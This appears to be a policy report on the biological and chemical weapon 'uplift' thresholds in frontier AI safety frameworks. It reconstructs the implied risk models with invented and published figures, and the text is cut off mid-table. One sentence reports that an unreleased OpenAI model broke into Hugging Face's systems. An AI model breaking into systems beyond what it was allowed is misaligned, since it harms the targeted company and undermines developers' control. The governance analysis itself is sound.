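# The risk model implied by uplift-based capability thresholds for AI

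## What does an uplift threshold say?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, publish policies on how they will handle the gravest dangers those models could bring. These policies have different names, but this report calls them all safety frameworks. Under a safety framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must put certain safeguards in place. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the aim as keeping the risks of such models at an acceptable level. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted the first framework that September, and METR later counted twelve developers with one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European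 Union's AI Act among the laws that have since built partly on these policies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons that depends on how much help a model gives. The fear is that a person who wants such a weapon, and would fail to make one alone, could succeed with a model's help. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model may give a good deal of uplift by spotting the mistake in a student's failed experiment, but it gives almost none by reciting facts, however alarming, that anyone can find in a library.

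### What happens when a model reaches a trigger

A capability threshold, or trigger, is a specified ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, reaching a threshold signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" if the safeguards stay the same, and therefore a need to upgrade them. A threshold is thus a claim about risk as well as a rule, and it would be in the wrong place if a model reached it and risk hardly increased.

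In outline, Anthropic's procedure under that version was to check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had examined in depth and, if so, to test it more fully. Its staff then had to show that the model fell well short of the threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger protections.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not release a model that has reached the "High" level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes a recommendation, and top management accepts or rejects it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards (*ChatGPT agent System Card*).

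A developer's obligations when a model crosses a threshold can change. Under its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

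### The triggers of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's High trigger covers a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and so enable them to "create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that the help has to change what the person can do, as uplift does. OpenAI measures this change against a baseline, which is the set of tools a person is assumed to have without the model. Its baseline is "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a model is judged to give.

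Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 novices could finish some laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 30 with last year's chatbots, and 35 with a new model. The new model adds 25 successful novices per 100 against the 2021 baseline but only 5 against last year's chatbots, which a developer might fairly consider negligible. If the baseline moves forward every year, a long run of models could therefore each add a little without any of them reaching the threshold, and novices would still end up far more capable than they began. A fixed baseline avoids this, but once freely available tools have passed the threshold, every later model of similar strength also counts as over it, including one that adds nothing to what people already have.

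"Novice" is also a slightly misleading word, because a random member of the public would not qualify. OpenAI means "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so a novice in these policies has basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist skill in the weapon concerned.

Alongside the trigger, OpenAI describes the danger as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors using known agents, but it does not quantify that increase. OpenAI also treats biological threats as more severe than chemical ones and uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category, so a model's rating on chemical weapons depends largely on its biology results.

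OpenAI's framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to rewrite it after one unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and a second, Astra, came close to the top threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework.

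Google revised its policy in April 2026 with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. One of them concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the paraphrase given by *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, a model reaches this level if it could enable actors with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of a CBRN attack that would cause severe harm. A new, lower level is nearly the same, but with "significant" harm in place of "severe", and the commentator complains that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. Google applies both levels, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes a separate assessment against each.

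Google sorts people by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic sort them by their training. A skilled biologist with little money falls into Google's group but not clearly into the other two. Google's level also includes risk and severity. When it added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs, Google DeepMind (2025) tied it to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people is an expected harm of ten deaths a year.

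A trigger worded this way makes explicit part of what the other wordings leave unsaid. To judge whether a model has reached it, someone has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm and expected harm "highly uncertain" because historical data was lacking, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention first.

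### Anthropic's trigger, phrase by phrase

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July and was still the latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The first row of the policy's table of thresholds concerns AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

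The phrase "significantly help" makes the test a change in what people can do, so a model's knowledge matters only if it makes a difference to someone. The phrase doesn't specify how large the change must be or how to measure it. If a novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, success becomes ten times as likely but remains remote. If the chance rises from 30% to 45%, success becomes only 1.5 times as likely, but that means 15 more successes in every 100 tries. Either could count as significant help, and a developer who measures the change as a ratio will set the threshold in a different place from one who measures it as a difference in probability.

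Anthropic doesn't name a baseline in the first row either. In the next row, on new kinds of weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Nothing in the text requires the same baseline for the first row, though that would be a natural reading.

"Basic technical backgrounds" sets the level of skill, with a degree in a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as the example. By that example, a mathematician who has never worked in a laboratory qualifies, whereas OpenAI specifies a relevant background. It is harder to tell which novices the phrase refers to. A model might help only the most gifted graduate in a thousand and be useless to the typical one. Read literally, the phrase would still cover that model, although the number of people it made dangerous would be a thousandth of what the phrase suggests. "Or groups" widens the range further,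 since five graduates who divide the work can do things that none of them could do alone, and the text gives no group size.

Anthropic's phrase "create/obtain and deploy" covers an attack from acquiring a weapon, including by theft or purchase, to using it. OpenAI's trigger covers only creation. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether a model has to help at every stage. If a graduate could make an agent with a model's guidance but would then have no idea how to release it, a strict reader would say the model had not helped with creating and deploying a weapon. A cautious reader would say it had, because the person might find the rest elsewhere. Advice may also be of limited use against some obstacles, such as getting materials without attracting notice, and the wording doesn't indicate how many people those obstacles stop.

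The last phrase, "serious potential for catastrophic damages", excludes small weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 version did not contain the phrase, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and set no minimum level of harm. A crude chemical device that might kill a handful of people would have fitted the old wording but does not obviously fit the new one. Neither "serious" nor "catastrophic" is defined by a number. Anthropic explains "catastrophic risk" in a footnote with extreme examples, such as existential threats, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The phrase describes how much damage a weapon could do, and nothing in the trigger indicates how likely anyone is to use it.

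### A speed limit and a limit on road deaths

A capability threshold resembles a speed limit. If a town sets a limit of 50 kilometres an hour to make its streets safer, a police officer can measure a driver's speed on the spot, with an inexpensive instrument, before anyone is hurt. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of harm itself, much as the town might decide to allow no more than five road deaths a year. That cap is closer to what the town cares about, but drivers can't check it as they drive, and the town can tell that it has been exceeded only after a sixth person has died.

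The same speed limit can go with very different numbers of deaths. At 50 kilometres an hour there might be two a year or twenty, depending on how many people drive, how many children walk to school and how quickly an ambulance arrives. Whoever picked 50 over 40 or 70 was relying on some picture of these things, written down or not. And if traffic triples, deaths may climb well past five although every driver keeps to the limit. (The comparison fails in one respect. A driver who does 60 has broken the law, while a developer whose model passes a trigger has broken nothing and only has to fit better brakes.)

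The frameworks do refer to risk. Anthropic wrote in 2025 of reducing it to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI uses the similar phrase "sufficiently minimize", but neither phrase comes with a probability or a number of deaths. Anthropic's current advice to the industry is somewhat closer to a risk threshold. Under it, a developer whose model reaches the first row should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This limits the change in probability. It would be a full risk threshold if we also knew the starting probability and how large an increase was too much.

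So each trigger depends, as the speed limit does, on a picture of its surroundings. The unstated values that must hold for a trigger to mark an important change in risk make up its implied risk model. Five quantities are missing from the wording:

- how many people have the basic training, and how many of those could carry out an attack with a model's help;
- how often such people would seriously try, in a given year;
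- what else would stop them, from the difficulty of laboratory work to the materials, the police and the release of the agent;
- how many people would die if an attack succeeded;
- how much of the danger the safeguards remove once the trigger has brought them into force.

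## Is there a risk model behind the wording, and how can it be recovered?

The developers might have the five missing quantities in internal documents or in the judgement of the staff who set the thresholds. Judging by what they have published, the developers have risk models in a loose sense, since they can describe who they fear might cause harm and how it would happen. But their frameworks contain no calculation that uses these descriptions to set the level of help at which stronger safeguards begin.

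### What the developers have said

Anthropic came closest to explaining its trigger in its October 2024 policy. It wrote that the ability in question might greatly enlarge "the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", and that it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". This is an argument about the capable pool, the people who could carry out an attack if they tried. If the pool grows and defences don't improve, risk rises, provided that some of the new members try. Anthropic didn't estimate how large the pool was, how much it would grow or how many of its members would act.

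An appendix to the same policy gave more of the scenario. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The appendix covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one of these would have counted. Today's novice row has "and" instead of "or", and it has none of the other details. Even in 2024, Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would prompt stronger measures.

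Another clue dates from May 2025, when Anthropic decided that its security standard need not protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Its weapons scenario, it explained, involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", and the few employees who might be able to steal a model made no significant difference to the risk. That reasoning makes sense if any one person is very unlikely to attack, so that only large numbers of people add up to a serious danger. (It also assumes that a thief would not pass the model on to everyone else.)

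In a paragraph on likelihood, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before, but rarely and with limited casualties. It cites a GovAI risk model, which uses the results of capability tests to estimate bioterrorism risk, as preliminary evidence that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of such attacks, and adds that a great deal of uncertainty remains. The trigger can't have come from the GovAI model, because the trigger's core wording dates from 2024 at the latest and the published model dates from 2025. The model may, however, be a reason for keeping the trigger.

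Anthropic also changed its emphasis between 2024 and 2026, from the number of people who could do harm to the size of the harm. In 2026 it argued that a biological attack could be so destructive that the expected harm would be substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". Both arguments can be true, but they depend on different quantities. If the case for concern rests on the risk of pandemics, for instance, evidence that attempts are rare would do little to weaken it, but evidence that novices could manage only small attacks would weaken it a great deal.

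OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described an experiment in which GPT-4, then its best model, gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift", too little to be conclusive. OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to turn such results into a risk threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried less about wholly new threats than about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". His remark identifies the kind of weapon, but not how many people might use a model to make one or how often they would try.

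### The footnotes to Anthropic's other weapons row

Anthropic is more explicit in the second row of its current table, which covers novel weapons. That row concerns AI that could replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Four footnotes specify the terms. The team is something like a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. A "small number" of specialists could mean, for example, hundreds. The baseline is again the AI of 2023, and the weapons are ones that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

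These footnotes identify the obstacle that the model removes and give a rough idea of how scarce the missing expertise is. They aren't a full risk model, because they don't say how many teams there are or how often such teams would try. But they are specific enough that a critic can object that there are really thousands of specialists, or that a lack of money stops such teams before a lack of expertise does. The novice row can't be challenged in this way because it has no budget, time limit, count of the people who already have the skill, or example of the harm.

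The novel-weapons row became this explicit only in May 2026. Until then it had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic conceded in April that many existing models already gave such help on a literal reading, and that this reading did not match the risks its policy was about. A month later, Anthropic rewrote the row to "better track the threat model of concern". To notice the mismatch, it must have had some idea of the danger that was separate from the wording.

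In the same document, Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether a model passes the novice threshold. Yet the July policy kept the April policy's wording for that threshold. Perhaps precision seemed less urgent there, since the company had been applying the matching protections to its strongest models since May 2025.

### From a limit on harm to a trigger

A developer with a complete risk model could derive its capability threshold by working backwards from the harm it was willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies do roughly this. A company first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly increase in expected deaths. It then builds a risk model that traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would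 exceed the risk threshold unless safeguards improved.

Other industries already have such limits. British nuclear regulation treats a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and her co-authors observed in 2024 that AI companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. OpenAI's wording still fitted that description a year later. In a footnote quoted by BGR, the company tied its thresholds to capabilities "that could lead to severe risk". A developer that ignores likelihood may set its threshold too low, because other obstacles may prevent the harm anyway.

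The middle step needs a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through every step and the damage done by a success. Anterola and colleagues use much the same product. For the novice trigger it helps to split the probability into stages and to add the safeguards:

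**expected harm per year = people × attempt rate × laboratory success × operational success × chance of escalation × severity × share of misuse that safeguards fail to stop**

- *People* are those with the training that the trigger describes.
- The *attempt rate* is the share of them who seriously try in a given year.
- *Laboratory success* is the chance that a person who tries can make the agent under good laboratory conditions.
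- *Operational success* is the chance that a person who can make it also gets past everything else: materials, set-up, detection and release.
- The *chance of escalation* is the chance that a release grows into an event of the size feared, as when an outbreak spreads instead of dying out.
- *Severity* is the number of deaths if it does.
- The last factor is the share of misuse that gets through. If safeguards stop 90% of it, the factor is 0.1.

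Uplift is a change, so the quantity of interest is how much more harm occurs with the model than without it. If the model affects only laboratory success, we can replace the laboratory success rate in the formula with the increase in that rate. The safeguards factor then applies to that increase, because a developer's safeguards can remove only the harm that its model adds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two novices a year would attempt an attack, 10% of those who could make the agent would get past the other obstacles, half of all releases would escalate, and an escalated attack would kill 10,000 people. Without safeguards, each percentage point that a model adds to the novices' chance of laboratory success then adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. A regulator who would accept at most 50 additional expected deaths a year should set the trigger at a gain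 of five percentage points. If attempts were ten times rarer, the same limit would put the trigger at 50 points. The right capability threshold can therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts, which is unrelated to AI.

Any such product can be wrong for two reasons. First, each probability has to hold for the people who have reached that stage, and they may be unusual. Those who attempt an attack might be more able than the average graduate, or more disturbed and less able, so a success rate measured on ordinary students may be too high or too low for them. Second, some stages can be passed by more than one route, and Anterola and colleagues point out that treating such a stage as a single route makes success look less likely than it is. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

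Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to follow such arithmetic mechanically. Past incidents are too few to supply good estimates, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the total. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, where capability thresholds go, and for now to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

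### Running the derivation in reverse

To recover an implied risk model, we start from the published trigger and ask which values would justify it. The trigger gives few of these values. It specifies what kind of people the AI would help, but not how many, and requires some increase in their chance of success. Anthropic's version also covers part of operational success and sets a vague minimum severity. The other factors are missing.

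Other parts of the documents give clues to these. The 2024 rationale implies a large increase in the number of people capable of an attack and no compensating improvement in defence. The appendix from the same year implies an attacker with money and a year to work. Definitions of harm give clues to severity. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its current policy, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any legal definition, such as the one in California's SB 53, which applies to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

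The safeguards that a developer pairs with a trigger also show whom it expects to stop. Anthropic's 2024 standard for protecting models against theft left out state programmes that specifically target the company, on the grounds that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase those programmes' ability to do harm. So the uplift in question goes to people who lack skills that states already have. In its February report, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which implies that brief help would not be enough to succeed in the laboratory.

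Some of these clues are stronger than others. A sentence written to justify the trigger is better evidence of the risk model than a footnote written for another purpose, and a detail that a company has since deleted may no longer reflect its view.

### Why one trigger fits many risk models

Even good clues are consistent with many risk models. Suppose a model reaches a trigger when it raises novices' laboratory success rate by 20 percentage points. Each column below describes a world in which a model has just reached that trigger. All the figures are invented.

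| | Frequent attempts | Rare pandemic | Rare, smaller attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic training | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added laboratory success | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Operational success | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of escalation | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths if it escalates | 10,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| **Extra deaths per year, no safeguards** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1** |
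| **Extra deaths per year, safeguards stop 90%** | **100** | **100** | **0.1** |

The model is equally capable in all three worlds, and the same trigger applies, yet the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand. Knowing the total expected harm would not be enough either. Expected deaths are the same in the world with frequent attempts and the pandemic world, but the model adds one escalated attack every ten years on average in the first and one every ten thousand years in the second.

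A trigger and its safeguards make sense together only if the extra harm is unacceptable without the safeguards and acceptable with them. The developer's limit, meaning the most extra harm it would accept, must therefore lie between the last two figures in a column. A limit of 200 extra deaths a year fits the world with frequent attempts and the world with the rare pandemic. In the world of the rare, smaller attack, however, the trigger would come much too early, at a two-hundredth of the harm the developer would accept. With a limit of half a death a year, the trigger suits the world of the rare, smaller attack, but the safeguards are far too weak in the other two.

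By the same reasoning, how effective a company requires its safeguards to be shows how much harm it expects without them. If stopping 99% of misuse is not enough, the harm without safeguards must be more than a hundred times what the company would accept. An OpenAI official quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that 99% performance would not do and that the company needed "near perfection". That would suggest either a very large harm without safeguards or a very strict limit, but a spoken remark is weak evidence, and it isn't clear that he meant the share of attacks stopped.

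Because of this freedom, a reconstruction can only give a range. Suppose the clues let us estimate six of the factors to within a factor of three in either direction. If every estimate erred in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 3⁶, or about 700. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about 15 (3 to the power of √6). An estimate of 100 deaths a year would then mean roughly 7 to 1,500.

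### What if the trigger is only a rule of thumb?

There may be no risk model behind the wording. People with different worries may simply have agreed on a phrase that sounded about right. Anterola and colleagues think companies set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". When they tried to derive a common threshold for biological risk themselves, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

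Anthropic's account of the purpose of its first policy gives the objection some support. It hoped the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, prompt other companies to adopt similar policies and build agreement about the risks. A memorable threshold could serve all three aims wherever exactly it was set. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the levels had turned out in practice to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The resemblance between the three developers' triggers is also weak evidence of a shared calculation, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within months of Anthropic's and may have borrowed the idea along with the format.

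A better risk model may also exist out of public view. Anthropic keeps its list of worrying capabilities confidential and redacts parts of its risk reports for safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether such a model exists.

I think the objection shows that a reconstruction can't tell us what anyone at these companies believed, but it can still help us judge whether a threshold is well placed. A legislature may settle on a drinking age of 18 as a compromise between 16 and 21, without consulting any studies, and the rule will still be a poor one if most of the harm falls on people aged 19. Similarly, whatever its drafters had in mind, a trigger for novices is well placed only if novices who get help would add appreciably to expected harm and the safeguards would remove most of that added harm.

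Some of these numbers can be checked. Murray and colleagues complain that predictions containing words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, and replacing those words with numbers makes the predictions easier to disprove. They also note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. In the frequent-attempts column, ten novices a year try to make a biological weapon. If novices had tried at that rate for twenty years before AI could help them, there would have been about 200 attempts, nearly all of them failures, and the police, hospitals or courts should have come across a good many. If they came across almost none, anyone defending the trigger has to give up that column and rely on the severity of a rare attack, or else argue that AI will make attempts more common.

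## What does the model give when numbers are put in?

The fullest public attempt to fill in the missing factors is the GovAI model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which Anthropic cited in its February risk report. Righetti starts from a test result, such as a trial in which AI helps more science graduates make a virus, and works out how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become. If AI reached the level that Righetti treats as worrying and nobody added safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in 100.

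These figures cover only attacks in which a lone actor makes a known virus and uses it to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. A lone actor here means one person or a group of at most five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The model leaves out anthrax, chemical weapons, larger groups and state programmes. The developers' triggers cover several of these, so a low figure from Righetti's model wouldn't show that a trigger is unnecessary. Righetti suggests treating the results as more of a lower bound on the total biological risk.

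### Six factors and three groups

Righetti multiplies the factors in the last section's formula, except for safeguards. The model includes no new safeguards because its purpose is to show how much harm they would have to prevent.

The model divides people into three groups by training: biologists whose PhDs involved hands-on laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and other working-age adults. Righetti counts only those who could afford the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000. The STEM graduates most closely match the novices in the developers' triggers.

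An attempt means at least a month of effort in a given year towards making a virus as a weapon. Righetti drew the values from education statistics, past attacks, interviews and surveys, and chose the final figures by judgement. The table gives the values for a world without further help from AI, and the rows in bold show the results of multiplying them.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | All |
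|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Operational success rate | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| **Capable pool** | **20,100** | **52,000** | **52,000** | **124,100** |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| **Attacks per year** | **0.0060** | **0.0016** | **0.0005** | **0.0081** |
| Chance of escalation into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
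| **Epidemics per year** | **0.0012** | **0.0003** | **0.0001** | **0.0016** |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **3,020** | **780** | **260** | **4,060** |

A fifth of the 150,000 biologists could make the virus in a good laboratory, or 30,000 people. About two-thirds of those, or about 20,000, could also get the materials, avoid detection and release the virus. If 0.3 in every million of them try each year, there will be 0.006 attacks a year, or one every 166 years. A fifth of attacks start an epidemic, so biologists would cause about 0.0012 epidemics a year. The other two groups bring the total to 0.0016 epidemics a year, a yearly chance of about 0.16%.

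In Righetti's baseline, the biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table but account for about three-quarters of the attacks. STEM graduates, the people the developers' triggers describe, account for less than a fifth. A trigger based on them makes sense only if AI could make them a larger part of the danger.

### A misleading label in the original tables

The percentages in the operational success row of Righetti's tables are success rates, although the row's label describes the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The model multiplies by these percentages directly, and a more detailed table gives nearly the same figures under the heading of operational success.

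Taking the label literally gives biologists a success rate of 33% and everyone else 67%, which is the wrong way round. The mistake is easy to miss because the two errors happen to cancel in the baseline chance, which still comes out at about 0.17% a year. Once AI helps novices, the errors no longer cancel, and the literal reading gives about 2.4% a year, roughly double the correct figure.

Righetti also gives different values for the two less-trained groups in different places. Their operational success rate is 33% in the summary, 26% in the tables of the main text and 50% in a passage that explains the estimate. The first two may be different averages of the same range, 10% to 70%. The geometric midpoint of that range is 26%, and a skewed distribution over it has a mean of about 32%. The choice has little effect on the baseline because biologists account for most of it. A rate of 33% gives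 a yearly chance of 0.17%, and 50% gives 0.20%. One table also lists a laboratory success rate of 0.05% for the "others" group instead of 0.1%, which lowers the total only slightly.

### Why medians do not multiply exactly

Righetti's headline results come from a simulation that runs the calculation 100,000 times, each time drawing every factor at random from a range of plausible values instead of using a single value for each. The median is the middle result, and 90% of results fall within the range Righetti reports alongside it.

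For the baseline, the median capable pool is 89,000 people (range 23,000 to 405,000). The median chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year (0.02% to 1.4%), and median expected deaths are about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000). The chance is close to the 0.16% in the table, but the deaths are half the table's figure.

Most of that gap comes from mixing means and medians. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people. The median is 1 million, but the mean is 3.7 million because the worst case pulls it up. Righetti's 2.5 million deaths is also a mean, for a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Severity in the model is lognormal, so its distribution is symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten, and the median of that range is about 1 million. With 1 million deaths in the table instead of 2.5 million, the total falls to about 1,600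 a year, much closer to the simulated 2,000.

The medians for separate groups also don't add up to the median of the total. Righetti's median chance of an attack in a given year is 0.35% from biologists, 0.1% from STEM graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three together is about 1%, because an unusually high draw for any one group can raise the total a lot, while a low draw can't take a group's contribution below zero. Medians multiply exactly only in special cases, such as when the factors are independent and lognormal. Righetti's model adds groups together and uses a different distribution for the success rates, which can't exceed 100%.

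Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated results, but "expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, which counts unlikely disasters in proportion to their size. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. A regulator who sets a limit on expected deaths would need to say whether it applies to the mean or the median.

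### When AI reaches the threshold

Righetti then asks how these results would change if AI passed two tests.

The first test is a randomised trial with 100 STEM graduates. One group has the internet and the best AI models available, in versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. The other has the internet and AI roughly as good as the best of 2023. Everyone gets a basic laboratory, three months and a $100,000 budget, plus a financial reward if they succeed. AI passes the test if it adds 10 percentage points to the share of people who make a virus about as complex as influenza. Anthropic's novice trigger doesn't specify these details.

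In the second test, STEM graduates have two weeks to write a plan for an attack with AI's help, and judges appointed by the US national security community grade the plans. AI passes if the plans average seven out of nine. In a 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

If AI passes both tests, Righetti changes the laboratory success rates and some of the attempt rates:

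| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success rate | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| **Capable pool** | **40,200** | **572,000** | **520,000** | **1,132,200** |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| **Attacks per year** | **0.0121** | **0.0343** | **0.0104** | **0.0568** |
| **Epidemics per year** | **0.0024** | **0.0069** | **0.0021** | **0.0114** |
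| **Expected deaths per year** | **6,030** | **17,160** | **5,200** | **28,390** |

Only the rise from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates comes from the trial. Righetti assumes that AI good enough to produce that rise would also double the biologists' success rate and help people without a science degree. Righetti also doubles the attempt rates of the two less-trained groups, reasoning that more people may try something that has become easier. Part of the rise in risk therefore comes from more attempts.

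The planning test has no visible effect on novices' operational success, which stays at 26% even though AI now helps them plan. Righetti attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel. Without AI, the few novices who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable, so they are also better at the remaining steps. With AI, many more ordinary people succeed in the laboratory, and they would do worse at the remaining steps if AI didn't help with those too. An AI model that passed only the laboratory test might therefore add less risk than the table suggests.

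In the simulation, the median pool of capable people grows from 89,000 to 981,000. The median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The pool grows elevenfold but the chance only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are less likely than a biologist to attempt an attack. STEM graduates now account for about 60% of the attacks. So in this model the developers' triggers describe the right people, provided AI helps them about as much as Righetti assumes.

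Whether the threshold is in the right place depends on how much added harm is too much. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure for the value of a life, and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This is a weak test because the definition ignores likelihood. Any epidemic in this model would meet it, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

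The British nuclear limits are more demanding. Spread over 8 billion people, 12,000 extra deaths a year is a risk of about 1.5 in a million for each person, just above their threshold for broadly acceptable risk. Using means instead of medians would make it about 6 in a million. A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for the deaths coming all at once, which many people would consider worse. Righetti thinks the risk calls for "action, but not overreaction", with safeguards that target misuse and leave AI useful for science and medicine.

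The uncertainty is large enough to make any such comparison unreliable. With AI past the threshold, the 90% range for expected deaths runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. A government with a limit of 5,000 deaths a year couldn't tell from this range whether the threshold was too cautious or far too lax.

Righetti also considers AI that passes a third test by helping people identify viruses that would spread widely. The number of capable people stays the same, but the chance that a release escalates rises from 20% to 30%, and the mean death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. An epidemic becomes only slightly more likely, at 1.3% a year, but expected deaths almost quadruple to 52,000. This ability is closer to Anthropic's row on novel weapons than to its novice row. The result supports Anthropic's 2026 emphasis on severity.

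### How reviewers changed the numbers

Because so many of the values rest on one person's judgement, Righetti paid eleven people to check them in March and April 2025. Six were experts in fields such as biosecurity and terrorism, chosen partly because they had disagreed in print. The other five were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Each read a draft, spent about five hours on the task and gave a low and a high value for every factor. They then saw the result the formula gave for their values and could give a different final answer if they thought that result was misleading. Finally, they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

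The table shows the median estimates before and after AI reaches the threshold on laboratory work and planning.

| | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable pool | 89,000 → 981,000 | | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
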